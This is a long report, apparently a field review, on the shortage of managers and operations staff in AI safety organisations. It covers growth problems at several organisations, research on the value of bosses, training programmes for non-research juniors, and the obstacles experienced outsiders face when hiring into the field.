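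People in the 2026 interviews described organisations that lacked, among other things, written procedures, a routine for handing over work when someone leaves, and ways to measure whether the organisation was doing well. One person from business was used to revenue and product figures and found nothing equivalent, so had to develop such measures as part of the job. Hiring more staff does little to fix these gaps if the new staff don't write down what they know either.

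Nobody has a strong incentive to write procedures down, because the people who know them are busy and the benefit goes mainly to their successors. A manager can make time for this work by treating it as part of the job, but an organisation with too few managers is the least likely to have one who does. The two interviewers suggested, as a hypothesis based on thin evidence, that missing staff and missing systems may make each other worse. If so, an organisation that hires a head of operations should give that person time to build systems before handing over the backlog.

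### Growth and management at three organisations

The few public accounts of management failure in the field concern growth and structure more than failed searches for managers. The most useful account is about Redwood Research, because its chief executive agreed with part of the criticism.

Redwood started in 2021 and received about $21 million in grants within roughly two years, a third of it for a shared office. In spring 2023, anonymous critics wrote that its research team had grown to 15 and then shrunk to 10, and that about ten people had left through layoffs or for other reasons. They described burnout, dismissals with little warning and work trials of up to four months, based on conversations with current and former staff. They also said that Redwood had temporarily brought in 30 to 50 juniors for a research programme in which many projects had too little mentoring. With 15 researchers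 to supervise them, that would have been only two or three juniors each. If the critics are right, either six research newcomers are far too many for one manager, or many of Redwood's researchers were not yet able to supervise.

Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, replied that its most important error so far had been "trying to scale up too quickly". This had strained leaders with little management experience and led to other organisational mistakes. He thought research output was too low, in substantial part because Redwood had lacked the right structure and solid enough management. Two people at Redwood's main funder had warned him several times about growing fast. He expected that with fewer staff, each would be better managed.

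In his reply, he also disputed some of the criticism, including the critics' ranking of Redwood's research and their claim that one project had begun without enough knowledge of the field. He said Redwood grew fast partly because it lacked a clear idea of what research it wanted to produce. More managers would not have supplied that idea, so the case supports growing more slowly at least as much as it supports hiring managers. His admission is still better evidence than the anonymous complaints, because a chief executive has little to gain from making it.

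The case of Conjecture, a for-profit AI safety company in London, is weaker. It grew from four people in late 2021 to at least 22 by 2023. The same critics argued that it had expanded before finding a promising line of research, and that managing so many people would make it harder to change direction. They also said that its founders had little experience of growing a research organisation, although one had led a software firm with more than 30 staff. They advised Conjecture to stop hiring juniors and to consider hiring a few senior people with management experience. Conjecture's leaders called the critique a hit piece, said that it relied on outdated information, and declined to answer point by point. They agreed that their research output had been weak, which they had already said publicly, but did not discuss the speed of growth. An outside commenter objected that decisions about when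 to hire depend on details outsiders seldom have. That objection is fair, especially since the critics mostly predicted trouble from fast growth and documented little of it.

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied risks to humanity's survival and helped to start research on AI safety, had the longest history of the three. Sandberg (2024), who worked there, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that in its early years it employed only three salaried researchers besides its director. It held very few planning meetings and gave little weight to structure or hierarchy. Sandberg writes that an informal structure can't last once an organisation passes a certain size, and that it is hard to replace it without creating bureaucracy or delegating poorly. In his opinion, the institute "somewhat failed" to do so.

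Sandberg says the institute also couldn't spend much of a £13.3 million grant it received in 2018, because Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had limited capacity to process hires and later stopped them. The freeze, which also covered fundraising, began in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, the institute blamed growing administrative obstacles within the faculty.

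Both accounts come from the institute's side, but Sandberg concedes that it invested too little in its relationship with the university and several times misjudged how others would receive its messages. A former employee who had dealt with the faculty for four years thought the director's handling of the relationship was probably the largest single cause of the closure. In a comment, a former employee also describes a culture of praising administrators for working extremely long hours when the institute could have fixed the arrangements that made those hours necessary. Better management might have helped, but the case involves bad relations with a host institution, and most independent nonprofits don't have a host.

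### What a manager is worth

Research on other industries gives some idea of how much managers matter. In *The Value of Bosses*, Lazear, Shaw and Stanton (2012) analysed records from June 2006 to May 2010 at a large, unnamed service company, where 23,878 workers dealt with customer transactions under 1,940 bosses. The records covered about 5.7 million working days. A computer timed each transaction, so the economists knew how many each worker completed per hour of work. Workers changed boss three or four times a year, so the economists could compare the same person's output under different bosses.

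Replacing a boss from the bottom tenth with one from the top tenth raised a team's output by at least as much as adding one worker to a team of nine, or about 11%. About a quarter of a boss's effect on a worker remained a year after they stopped working together. An average boss contributed an estimated 1.75 times as much as an average worker. The peer-reviewed version by Lazear, Shaw and Stanton (2015) gives the same main results.

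The comparison between good and bad bosses is better supported than the figure of 1.75. Every worker in the data had a boss, so the economists needed an extra assumption to estimate what a team would produce without one. The figure of 1.75, though less certain, is the relevant one for an AI safety organisation with an empty management post.

These jobs also differ greatly from research. The workers repeated one short task about ten times an hour, while a research project can take a year and its value may remain in dispute. The bosses mostly taught and motivated people, and seldom hired them or assigned their tasks. Good managers might be more valuable in research, because they can stop a team from spending eight months on the wrong question, a contribution this study could not measure. But Lazear and colleagues except academia from their general view of bosses, because academics have much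 more control over their own work. An independent senior researcher may gain little from a manager.

Their model is useful for thinking about how many people one manager should supervise. If a manager has N workers, the benefit each gets from the manager is proportional to 1/N^θ, where θ measures how much workers compete for the manager's time. At θ = 0, the manager's help is like a lecture, which benefits each person just as much however many attend. At θ = 1, it is like individual tutoring, where doubling the number of pupils halves what each receives and leaves the total benefit unchanged. At θ = 0.5, doubling the number of workers reduces each one's benefit by 29% and raises the total by 41%.

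Each junior researcher seems to need separate guidance, since advice on one person's experiment seldom helps the next person, whereas a head of people can write one clear pay policy that serves many staff. If so, an organisation can double its staff without doubling its senior operations team, but it will need nearly twice as many research supervisors to give juniors the same help.

One of the interviewers behind MATS's 2024 study valued a manager at 2.5 to 5 workers, much more than 1.75. He credited the manager with half the output of a team of five to ten, assuming the organisation couldn't have hired the team otherwise. If the founders could have supervised half of those people themselves, the manager's contribution would be much smaller, although the founders would have lost research time.

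Workers with better bosses were less likely to leave the company. This finding may apply to AI safety more easily than the findings on output, because it doesn't depend on timing a task. When a nonprofit of 15 people with poor records keeps a good employee for an extra year, it also avoids a search for a replacement and a handover, which would take time from people who already have too little.

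## Career routes and training programmes for junior non-research staff

An organisation that can't find managers can look for juniors who might become managers. But most training for newcomers to AI safety prepares them for research, and people who would rather run programmes or organisations have had few ways into the field. Several field-building groups started programmes for them in 2026.

### Two ways into the field

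Someone who wants to do research can take an introductory course from BlueDot, learn machine-learning engineering at the ARENA bootcamp, do a part-time mentored project through SPAR, and then apply to MATS. The next steps are junior and then senior research jobs. Work done at each stage can support an application for the next.

Few people get through every stage of the research route, though rejected applicants at least know what to try next. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but its author had not yet published the figures behind this claim. SPAR is easier to enter. Kairos (2026), which runs it, received 6,000 applications for one round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people, or about one in twelve. MATS found that employers lack senior researchers to supervise fellows who finish.

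In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation described the typical route into operations or field-building as running a university AI safety group and then hoping to be hired directly, with no steps in between. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* concludes that personal connections are a generalist's most promising way to a job. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the announcement of a 2026 online panel, likewise describes the way in as largely informal and dependent on referrals. One of the three panellists, Helena Tran, founded a student group at UC Irvine and became a programme manager at Constellation. The other two joined AI safety organisations after careers elsewhere. Their short biographies mention no training programme for operations staff.

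Some employers recruit junior staff from among their volunteers. One person who runs educational programmes said their team found many of its best people by noticing which volunteers got things done, and now holds volunteer days partly for this reason. This lets employers see people's work before offering them a job, but only people who live nearby and can afford to work unpaid can take part.

Several years ago, a newcomer could become known by starting a project. Kairos and Constellation think this has become harder because a new project now has to fit in with many existing organisations, and the people who run them already know each other. They aren't sure whether the change is bad overall.

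### How many places each route has

Kairos and Constellation estimated in April 2026 that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, and that about seven non-research fellowships would train around 300. That would be seven or eight research places for every non-research place. The research fellows alone would number about twice the 1,100 people in the best count of the whole field.

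The estimate of research fellows is a projection from public and private information, including some data that ended in late 2024. It combines very different programmes, counting SPAR's part-time participants the same as people who move to Berkeley for months. One SPAR round of 500 would make up at least a fifth of the total. Someone who does SPAR in spring and MATS in autumn is probably counted twice.

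The figure of 300 overstates the supply of operations staff, because none of the seven programmes mainly teaches operations. Tarbell trains journalists, Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab help founders, Horizon and Talos prepare people for policy jobs in the United States and Europe, and Frame trains communicators. Pathfinder supports student organisers, most of whom still intend to become researchers. Kairos and Constellation estimate that Pathfinder and a few places on Constellation's Astra Fellowship together lead to only 5 to 10 field-building hires a year.

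How to classify policy programmes is debatable. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships, which together take somewhere in the mid-hundreds of fellows a year, and Kairos and Constellation include some of these in their list of research programmes. Kairos and Constellation were also promoting a new programme of their own. But they name every programme they counted, and moving a few to the other list would add few places for future operations managers.

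### Status, pay and something to show

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that the field rewards researchers more than other staff, including leaders of organisations. People compete to lead companies and political parties because leaders get more money and status, but the founder of an AI safety organisation takes on more risk and responsibility than a researcher, often without either reward. The review has no data on this. An experienced hiring manager in the effective altruism community has said that leadership and strategy probably carry the most status in AI safety, and that policy expertise carries a lot too. The same person thought management and communications had less status than they should, mostly because technical people underestimate them. The two accounts conflict on leaders, but neither suggests that junior staff gain much prestige by choosing operations.

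*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that technical posts typically offer better salaries, but gives no figures. Advertised pay provides a partial check on this claim. The salaries in the table come from Kairos's 2026 hiring round and its 2025 job advert, *Founding Generalist*. The stipends come from a listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, MATS, and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*.

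| Post or programme | Advertised pay |
|---|---|
| Founding generalist at Kairos, 2025 | $90,000–150,000 a year |
| Generalist at Kairos, 2026 | $105,000–145,000 a year, up to $200,000 in the Bay Area |
| Head of a team or programme manager at Kairos, 2026 | $140,000–195,000 a year, up to $270,000 in the Bay Area |
| Generator Residency, for generalists, 2026 | $6,000 a month, plus housing and travel |
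| MATS, all tracks, winter 2027 | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel |
| Astra Fellowship, mostly research, 2026 | $8,400 a month |

Trainees have little financial reason to prefer research. MATS pays its fellows only $400 a month more than Generator pays its residents, and MATS fellows on non-technical tracks get the same stipend as the rest. Astra's stipend is the highest, but it doesn't list housing among its benefits, so a fellow who has to rent a room in Berkeley may end up with less. If researchers earn more, the difference must arise after training. The fairest test would be to compare one organisation's adverts for a researcher and an operations manager with equal experience, but none of Kairos's posts is for a researcher.

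Tangible output probably matters more to juniors than stipends. A research fellow leaves with a paper or report that any employer can read. Someone who organised a good retreat can say that forty people came and nothing went wrong, but an employer who wasn't there can't tell how much of that was their doing. Kairos and Constellation describe a trap in which organisations won't give important operations work to untested juniors, who then have nowhere to prove themselves. A familiar programme on a CV also helps. The hiring manager quoted above had hired four people whose commitment was less obvious on paper than a MATS graduate's would be, and thought they might have passed over two or three of them if whoever read the CVs had not recognised what made them stand out.

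Employers also take a bigger risk when they hire a junior for operations than for research. A weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time, but an operations assistant who misses a visa deadline can leave a colleague without the right to work. One person suggested an operations fellowship that would hire juniors centrally and place them at several organisations to do entry-level tasks, but suspected that none existed because organisations feared such mistakes. Another person had heard the same concern from organisations.

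### The case that the pipeline is over-optimised for researchers

The most detailed criticism of this arrangement dates from 2025. Its author had finished Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for people not yet at university, and then spent six months applying unsuccessfully to other fellowships. After about 30 hours of research and conversations with people in the field, the author argued that AI safety had built its talent pipeline too much around researchers. The author counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, of which only three were for non-research work, and none of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants.

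According to this argument, the fellowships turn away people who would be mediocre researchers but excellent at something else. Someone better at research than 94% of applicants would still be rejected, even though the same person might be better than 99% at government work. Those who get in are more likely to stay in AI safety, and some later move into advocacy or run organisations, where they rely on what is probably their second-best skill. Newcomers see mainly research fellowships and conclude that research is the approved way to help. Employers come to treat a research fellowship as proof of commitment, which gives former researchers an advantage even when they apply for management jobs.

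The replies mostly disputed the claim about management jobs. The author had imagined two applicants for a senior post managing people. One had gone through MATS, become a researcher and been promoted to research manager. The other had an MBA, had managed people at a technology company, and discovered AI safety in mid-career. The hiring manager would choose the former researcher, because he or she had already taught such people to manage adequately but doubted that anyone could teach the MBA enough technical knowledge to set priorities. Commitment was easy to show and rarely decided the matter. A mathematician who had been a civil servant agreed, and recalled teaching maths to non-technical people at an effective altruism organisation, who all eventually dropped out.

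These replies are persuasive about people who manage technical research, but they have little bearing on a head of operations, who has to choose a payroll system and handle a complaint but doesn't need to rank experiments. The criticism still applies to such posts, though its weak point is the evidence about demand, which comes from a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism. The author classed all seven of the skills those leaders most wanted as related to management or communications. The hiring manager objected that leadership and policy expertise are different from management, and that nobody knows how to train people in leadership well.

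Another reply proposed starting with an introductory course for context, then doing a part-time project outside research. SPAR has since moved in this direction. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, an August 2026 list of projects from the Generator Residency, describes residents who were recruiting mentors for a generalist category at SPAR and helping to set up its projects.

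### Student groups

Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship gives student organisers money for their groups and pairs them with more experienced organisers. According to Kairos's *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, it pays for group expenses through a card with a spending limit, so students don't have to claim the money back or pay tax on it. By late 2025, Kairos had distributed more than $1.4 million to these groups. It also ran workshops in the Bay Area, called OASIS, for leading organisers. Kairos reports that Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100.

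Running a group is operations work. An organiser has to find speakers, keep to a budget, recruit course leaders and persuade volunteers to turn up every week. However, most organisers study computer science or a similar subject and can become researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives this as a reason why so few go into field-building, but suggests that more of them now consider it because of Kairos's work.

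There is little evidence about what organisers do afterwards. Kairos used an AI agent to search for former participants, had staff check each result by hand, and found about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. It calls this number conservative and believes its programmes caused a large fraction of these moves. But the 80 include people from SPAR, which trains researchers, and Kairos does not say how many came from Pathfinder or how many work in operations. Kairos had already trained more than 600 people by late 2025, so the 80 are fewer than one in seven participants, although many of the others were presumably still students.

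Khire, yix and colleagues (2026) report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that more than 15 members of their university's group found AI safety roles in what they call an outlier year. They advise other groups to look deliberately for promising members and invest heavily in them. In a testimonial that Kairos selected for the website of its *Pathfinder Fellowship*, João, an organiser at Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil, wrote that without the programme his group probably wouldn't exist, or would have had about a fifth of its impact.

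Kairos has since received $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work. It plans to fund regional organisers who each serve several groups, and one Generator resident has been designing a scheme to place experienced organisers full-time with university groups. Either would give student organisers a paid job between running a group and joining an established organisation, a step the non-research route has lacked.

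### The field-building places at Astra

Astra is a funded fellowship of about five months at Constellation's offices in Berkeley, and it has reserved a few places for field-builders. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* is by a woman who held one of these places after organising an effective altruism community. The place brought her to the Bay Area and gave her a mentor, new contacts and six months to work full-time on her professional development. She writes that she can't imagine an outsider becoming a field-builder without a similar opportunity. Hers is the only detailed account of the track among the sources discussed here, and she benefited from it.

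Constellation reports that more than 80% of the Astra fellowship's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. That figure covers the whole fellowship, so it doesn't show how the field-builders did, and every former fellow Constellation quotes works in research or policy.

The Generator Residency seems to have replaced Astra's field-building places, though Constellation's descriptions of Astra conflict. The fellowship's page describes streams for empirical research and for strategy and governance, but no separate stream for field-building. Constellation's *Programs* still includes field-building among Astra's subjects and lists Generator alongside Astra.

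### The Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation created Generator for people who want to run projects or organisations. They planned to host 15 to 30 residents at Constellation's offices from 15 June to 28 August 2026, with applications due by 27 April. Residents received a stipend plus housing and travel, and most people from outside the United States could get help with a visa.

In the first few weeks, residents were to write and revise project proposals and meet people in the field. They would then carry out a project alone or in a group, with a budget and a mentor from an organisation such as Redwood Research or METR. The organisers also planned seminars and individual meetings, and said they would help residents find jobs, turn a project into a new organisation or hand it to an existing one. They described the projects as lasting roughly three months, but the residency ran for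 less than eleven weeks, so residents who spent the first three weeks choosing a project had about eight left to work on it. Some could continue for three more months, in person or part-time from elsewhere.

The organisers' suggested projects included running a specialist conference, distributing travel grants, and building work tests and referral systems for two or three small organisations. The last project would address a shortage of working systems as well as a shortage of staff.

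The first cohort had 27 residents. A few worked directly for a senior person or an employer. Matt Handzel became chief of staff to Jeff Alstott, who was starting a new organisation. Handzel spent most of his time on recruiting, which involved writing job descriptions, building the system for handling applications and approaching candidates. Eliana Du was chief of staff to Nicole Ross, who leads a team at Constellation. Du dealt with email and helped with a search for a chief executive. Andrew Wei worked on recruiting and strategy at METR.

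Many more residents worked on bringing people into AI safety or finding places for them. Two organised an eight-day course in Washington for 15 technical specialists interested in policy. Chanden Climaco invited 40 leading debaters to a weekend about AI risk. Bryan Sukidi built Talent Commons, a directory where organisations share information about applicants who have consented. Others planned workshops for experienced professionals, advised founders or supported student groups. A few projects were closer to research, such as a platform for interviewing AI models about their welfare.

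At least one project, Talent Commons, has continued after the summer. Kairos has made it the first major task of a new team and is testing it with other organisations. However, Sukidi built it at Kairos, so this isn't quite an outside employer adopting a resident's work.

Kairos and Constellation have not published how many people applied or how many residents have since found jobs. They aim to place most of those who want jobs within 12 months of the end of the programme, that is, by the end of August 2027. Kairos already calls the first cohort successful, without saying by what measure. In September 2026 the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board listed a job for a head of Generator, who would run each residency round from recruiting to placement. Kairos plans to continue the programme but has not given dates for a second round.

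### Gen Stream in London

Gen Stream is a one-week, in-person programme in London for about 15 juniors. Its organisers, who are early in their own careers, want to help people who can't yet get into longer programmes. They say Generator is for people who already have experience, takes place only in the United States and runs once a year. They look for student organisers who need professional experience, and for career-changers who can get things done but know less about AI safety.

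Participants can start with a 90-minute online course. On the first day in London, they hear about problems at AI safety organisations. On the second day, each participant completes a task using spreadsheets, databases and AI tools, which an evaluator grades. On the third day, they try several kinds of work and interview the people whose problems they might solve. On the fourth day, small teams build something for a partner organisation, such as a hiring process. They present it on the fifth day and leave with a portfolio and a plan for the next 30 days.

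The graded task may be the most useful part of Gen Stream's programme. Employers spend many hours on work tests, and if several trusted Gen Stream's grading, a participant could use one result in several applications. A single day of building can show little else, since a hiring process can only be tested in an actual hiring round. Gen Stream has run a pilot, but its website has no pilot results and no date for the next cohort. Gen Stream also warns there that a cohort may not run if too few suitable people apply.

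### Whether short programmes can produce managers

A ten-week residency can show employers some of what a junior can do. A resident who organises a workshop has to find a venue, persuade speakers to take part and decide what to do if some cancel. An employer can check whether the event took place and ask the mentor how much help the resident needed. This gives the junior a reference from someone in the field, which in informal hiring only people with existing contacts would otherwise have. The test is incomplete, since the projects last about eight weeks and some employers find even a three-month research fellowship too short to judge someone by.

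Managing people takes longer to learn because the effects of a manager's decisions take time to appear. A new manager might set vague goals in January, notice in April that the work has gone wrong, have a difficult conversation in May, and find out by autumn whether it helped. None of the published descriptions of Generator projects mentions supervising employees. Dillon Nguyen, who coordinates other organisers as co-president of Stanford's student group, comes closest, but student volunteers don't rely on him for a salary and can leave at any time.

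The chief-of-staff placements probably teach the most about management, since the resident watches an experienced person decide whom to hire and what work to drop. They also free some of that person's time almost immediately. To train future COOs, the field could offer more of these placements and extend them to a year, though fewer residents would then choose their own projects.

A senior post requires much more experience than a junior one. Kairos's new head of Generator will probably manage a small team as the programme grows. A former resident who ran one good workshop has done part of that job on a small scale, but has not hired anyone, set anyone's pay or dealt with a struggling employee. Five of the ten posts Kairos advertised in its 2026 hiring round were for heads of programmes or teams. Its own training may supply people for the other five much sooner than for these senior posts.

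Kairos now estimates that its most promising participants, roughly the top 10% of people in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder, need five to nine months before they have an impact. It used to expect one to three years. Kairos thinks the main reason for the change is that people feel more urgency and change careers sooner. A junior who starts useful work after six months may still need years before they can manage a team.

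The residency could still noticeably increase the number of junior hires. If all 27 residents looked for jobs and just over half found them, that would be 14 hires, compared with the 5 to 10 field-building hires a year that Kairos and Constellation estimated before the residency. Some of these people would have found jobs anyway, since the organisers chose them for their ability. Kairos and Constellation could estimate the residency's effect by comparing how many residents and how many nearly accepted applicants work in AI safety a year later.

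Training juniors also takes time from experienced staff, who are already scarce. If each of the 27 residents met a mentor for an hour a week, the programme used about 300 hours of mentors' time in one summer. That time may be well spent if residents later take over work from busy directors, but less so if most of them recruit more newcomers, who will also need managers.

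## Hiring experienced managers and operations staff from other fields

AI safety organisations could hire some of the many people who have already spent years managing teams in companies, charities and governments, instead of waiting for junior staff to gain the same experience. Many such people now apply, but employers find that few of them know the field well. Applicants complain that employers can't recognise experience gained elsewhere.

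The most detailed evidence on these applicants comes from 25 follow-up interviews by the two career-changers who had interviewed organisations in spring 2026. They spoke to 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field, and to seven organisation leaders and people who match candidates with jobs. The professionals averaged 15 years of experience, in areas such as technology, law, government and healthcare. Most came forward because of the interviewers' first article, so the sample probably includes more frustrated applicants than a random one would. It also mixes people who had found jobs with people still looking.

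### How a search loses experienced outsiders

Nearly all the organisations in the spring interviews found candidates mainly through personal connections, such as acquaintances, people they had met at conferences or suggestions from departing employees. A referral takes little effort and is informative, because a trusted colleague has seen the candidate work. But someone who has run operations at a hospital for twenty years is unlikely to know anyone who could refer them.

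If nobody suitable turns up, the chief executive advertises, but the advert is hard to word. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes six months of trying to enter the field as a freelance web designer. In the comments, Ben West, who hires generalists, listed ways he had considered to ask for highly skilled people. The word "senior" may put off talented young applicants. Requiring experience in the same job excludes people who have done similar work, and asking for "highly skilled" people mostly tests applicants' confidence. Acquaintances who know his standards can judge for him who meets them, but relying on them means he doesn't hire from outside his circle.

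Some outsiders never find the job advert, and others can't interpret it. Five professionals in the second study described jobs that seemed to combine all of an organisation's unmet needs, and four described job titles that other industries don't use. "Chief of staff" can mean a strategist at one organisation and an administrative assistant at another.

Others apply in large numbers. One organisation received 670 applications for one special-projects post. Reported reading times range from 30 seconds to about five minutes per candidate, so reading 670 applications would take between six and 56 hours. A reviewer with 30 seconds per candidate will probably look for familiar names, which don't include regional health authorities.

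Language models have made written applications less useful to employers. People can now apply with almost no effort, so applying is no longer much evidence of interest, and a well-argued answer no longer shows that the applicant can think clearly. Recruiters also see CVs that match the advert too closely to be true. One recruiter spoke to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their own CVs. This hurts honest outsiders most, since a good written answer used to be one of the few ways to impress an employer without knowing anybody there. Employers also have another reason to prefer referrals.

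Application forms often also ask about motivation. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that in practice tested whether someone had attended the right events, completed the right programmes and learned the vocabulary. One person who matches candidates with employers had to screen for taste, judgement and a distinctive online presence, none of which had an agreed definition. According to 80,000 Hours, experienced applicants often fail at this early stage because their short answers don't show that they understand the organisation's priorities. They then get a rejection too vague to show them what was missing.

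The remaining candidates usually take a work test. Nearly all the employers in the spring interviews relied on these tests for operations posts. At one organisation, candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well by setting priorities and exercising independent judgement. This is a reason not to select mainly on CVs, and evidence against the idea that long experience in another field is enough.

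A work test is useful only if it resembles the job. One applicant's test covered different skills from those the job description centred on. Some tests last several days and take place in person, which excludes people who can't get a visa or time off work.

At the interview stage, small research organisations may have nobody who can judge an experienced finance or communications manager. The second study includes eight accounts of interviewers who were still learning to assess the function they were hiring for. Some relied on questions written by AI or were early in their own careers. A work trial often follows the interviews. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a post managing a small team, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a trial. Higher-level jobs in this person's previous industry had required less.

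Some hiring processes are shorter. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Career Bootcamp Lead*, a 2026 job advert from a charity that recruits from much the same community, lists a test task, a 20-minute screening interview, two final interviews, a one-day trial and reference checks. A candidate with a full-time job would still have to find most of two working days for this.

Applicants together spend far more time on a search than the employer does. The two interviewers give the example of 500 people who each spend four hours applying, for a total of 2,000 hours. Even if 90% of the applications took no effort, the other 50 would take 200 hours. Some of this time is useful, as 80,000 Hours points out, because applicants learn about the field from work tests and interviews. They would learn more if they were told why they were rejected. One organisation sends the same general comments to everyone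 rejected at a given stage, which takes little time.

Some employers say they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. A commenter who had worked in regulated financial services said that employers there accept bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about unfilled posts. A poor manager does more harm to a nonprofit with twelve staff than to a bank, but so does an unfilled management post. One technology professional recommended making an offer to the first candidate who meets every requirement. This makes most sense where suitable people are rare, because finding a second candidate to compare may take just as long again.

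### What three requirements do to 300 applications

Employers want competence at the job, context and mission alignment, and the last two are easy to confuse. A commenter on Marais's post has context without alignment in his current job. He understands his employer's product, plans and important contacts very well but doesn't think much of the product, and would leave for a better job. The spring interviews suggest that employers sometimes mistake a lack of context for a lack of alignment, so they might reject a hospital manager who worries about AI but has never heard of METR.

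Suppose 300 people apply for a post, of whom 30% are competent, 20% are aligned and 10% have context. If having one of these traits makes a person neither more nor less likely to have another, the expected number with all three is 300 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.8. If the employer is willing to teach context after hiring, applicants need only the first two traits, and the expected number who have both is 300 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 18.

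Competence, alignment and knowledge are probably not independent among applicants, and the result depends heavily on how they are related. In this table, the percentage of applicants with each trait stays the same from row to row.

| How the traits are related | Applicants with all three | Applicants who qualify if context is taught later |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.8 | 18 |
| Everyone with context is aligned | 9 | 18 |
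| Everyone with context is aligned, and a tenth of aligned applicants are competent | 3 | 6 |
| Everyone with context is aligned, and none of them is competent | 0 | 10 |

Most people who have read a lot about AI risk did so because it worries them, so nearly everyone with context is probably also aligned. In the second row, this raises the number of people with all three traits from 1.8 to 9, since 30% of the 30 people with context are competent. Teaching context then doubles the number of qualified applicants instead of multiplying it by ten.

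More competent applicants for senior posts may also tend to be less aligned. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports anecdotally that employers mostly find juniors who are aligned and seniors who aren't. The third row reflects this by assuming that only a tenth of the aligned applicants can do the job. That leaves six qualified people even if the employer teaches context, since teaching it can't help with applicants who don't care about the mission.

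The last row describes a field where only juniors have context. All 90 competent applicants are among the 270 without context, so a third of those 270 are competent, including ten of the 30 who are aligned. An employer who requires context finds nobody suitable, however many people apply, while one who teaches it can choose from ten candidates.

Nobody has measured which row is closest to reality. Kairos and Constellation's estimate of zero to five qualified applicants fits every row except the second. One hiring manager in the second study regularly found at least 20 applicants per round who looked ready for the next stage, but looking qualified on paper is a lower standard than having all three traits. Employers could find out which row best fits their own posts by scoring applicants on each trait separately and keeping the scores.

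Rare traits also make selection less reliable. Suppose an employer's process is remarkably accurate, passing 95% of suitable applicants and only 5% of unsuitable ones. If only 1.8 of 300 applicants are suitable, about 17 people pass, and fewer than two of them are suitable. If 18 are suitable, about 31 pass, and 17 of them are suitable. An employer who insists on all three traits therefore needs more stages to find the right person, which may partly explain why searches take so long.

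### Whether newcomers can learn the context in time

80,000 Hours gives three reasons why employers want senior operations staff who already know the field. First, these staff sometimes stand in for their organisation's leaders, so they have to understand the reasons for its decisions. A team that thinks humanity could go extinct within ten years, or that its work may mainly benefit future digital minds, will spend money differently from an ordinary charity. Second, people work better and are happier in an organisation whose mission and culture suit them. Third, the field has a lot of unwritten knowledge that takes time to absorb, and busy staff are reluctant to teach it.

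Only the first of these reasons shows that the job itself requires context. The second is mostly about alignment and working habits, such as putting probabilities on beliefs and explaining one's reasoning openly, which some good managers would dislike. The third is about the effort of teaching, which an employer has to weigh against the months a post would otherwise stay empty.

Several people in the spring interviews thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most of these jobs in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years or decades to develop. One organisation had hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. This person reportedly learned enough within weeks and greatly improved the organisation's efficiency. This is a single success described by someone arguing for this view, but it shows that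 fast learning is possible in at least one kind of job.

A commenter who had run a small AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted that anyone could learn the context in weeks without far more individual mentoring than organisations provide, and suspected that people who claimed otherwise had low standards. He thought a newcomer could learn to summarise the field's competing worldviews in a few bullet points and wrongly believe they understood them, a mistake he had made himself. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* goes further, claiming that field-building jobs require unwritten knowledge that no other field or reading group can provide.

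The two sides may mean different things by "enough". A new manager could plausibly follow a strategy meeting after a month, but predicting which of two research programmes the director would cut is much harder. Organisations could test this by asking new senior staff, after one, three and six months, to write down how they would decide a few real questions, and then comparing their answers with the leaders' decisions.

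The sceptical commenter, who said he had little management experience himself, also warned about promotion. An employer who hires someone who isn't aligned or doesn't understand strategy may have to keep them out of senior posts, which can create tension. This matters little for an accountant who wants to remain an accountant. But another organisation might later hire that person for a job they would do badly, because their CV now includes AI safety experience. His warning applies less to aligned newcomers who lack only context, because working at an AI safety organisation is probably one of the fastest ways to gain it.

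The case for hiring outsiders is strongest in hard operations, where someone who knows nothing about AI safety could check the work. 80,000 Hours agrees that the bar is usually lower for well-defined jobs such as building HR or IT systems. Of the people interviewed in the spring, the one with the most hiring experience thought that having worked at another nonprofit was the best sign of a good operations hire, because nonprofit staff already know about grant cycles and charity regulation. Outsiders also have an advantage with governments and large companies, where contacts and credibility can take a decade to build.

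Familiarity with AI safety matters more in roles where a bad decision can go unnoticed for months. For example, a fellowship manager who chooses weak mentors may not discover the mistake until a year later. People interviewed in the spring also disagreed about how much research background a research manager needs. One thought it was essential, while another thought seniority mattered more.

A COO's job includes both kinds of work. An experienced outsider could design the pay scale and management structure from the start, while the chief executive continues to make the strategic decisions for the first six months and explains each one to the new COO. A chief of staff has less time to learn if they must answer on the chief executive's behalf from the first week.

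How much a newcomer has to learn before making decisions depends on the organisation as well as the job. 80,000 Hours contrasts the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose detailed worldview affects all its work, with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which works in many areas and has less of a house view. A newcomer has more to learn at MIRI.

### What happens to people who try to move

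Thirteen of the people in the second study called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Most of the professionals had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses, conferences and mentoring. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Nine didn't know which qualities or achievements employers wanted, and three organisations said they had trouble interpreting experience from outside the field.

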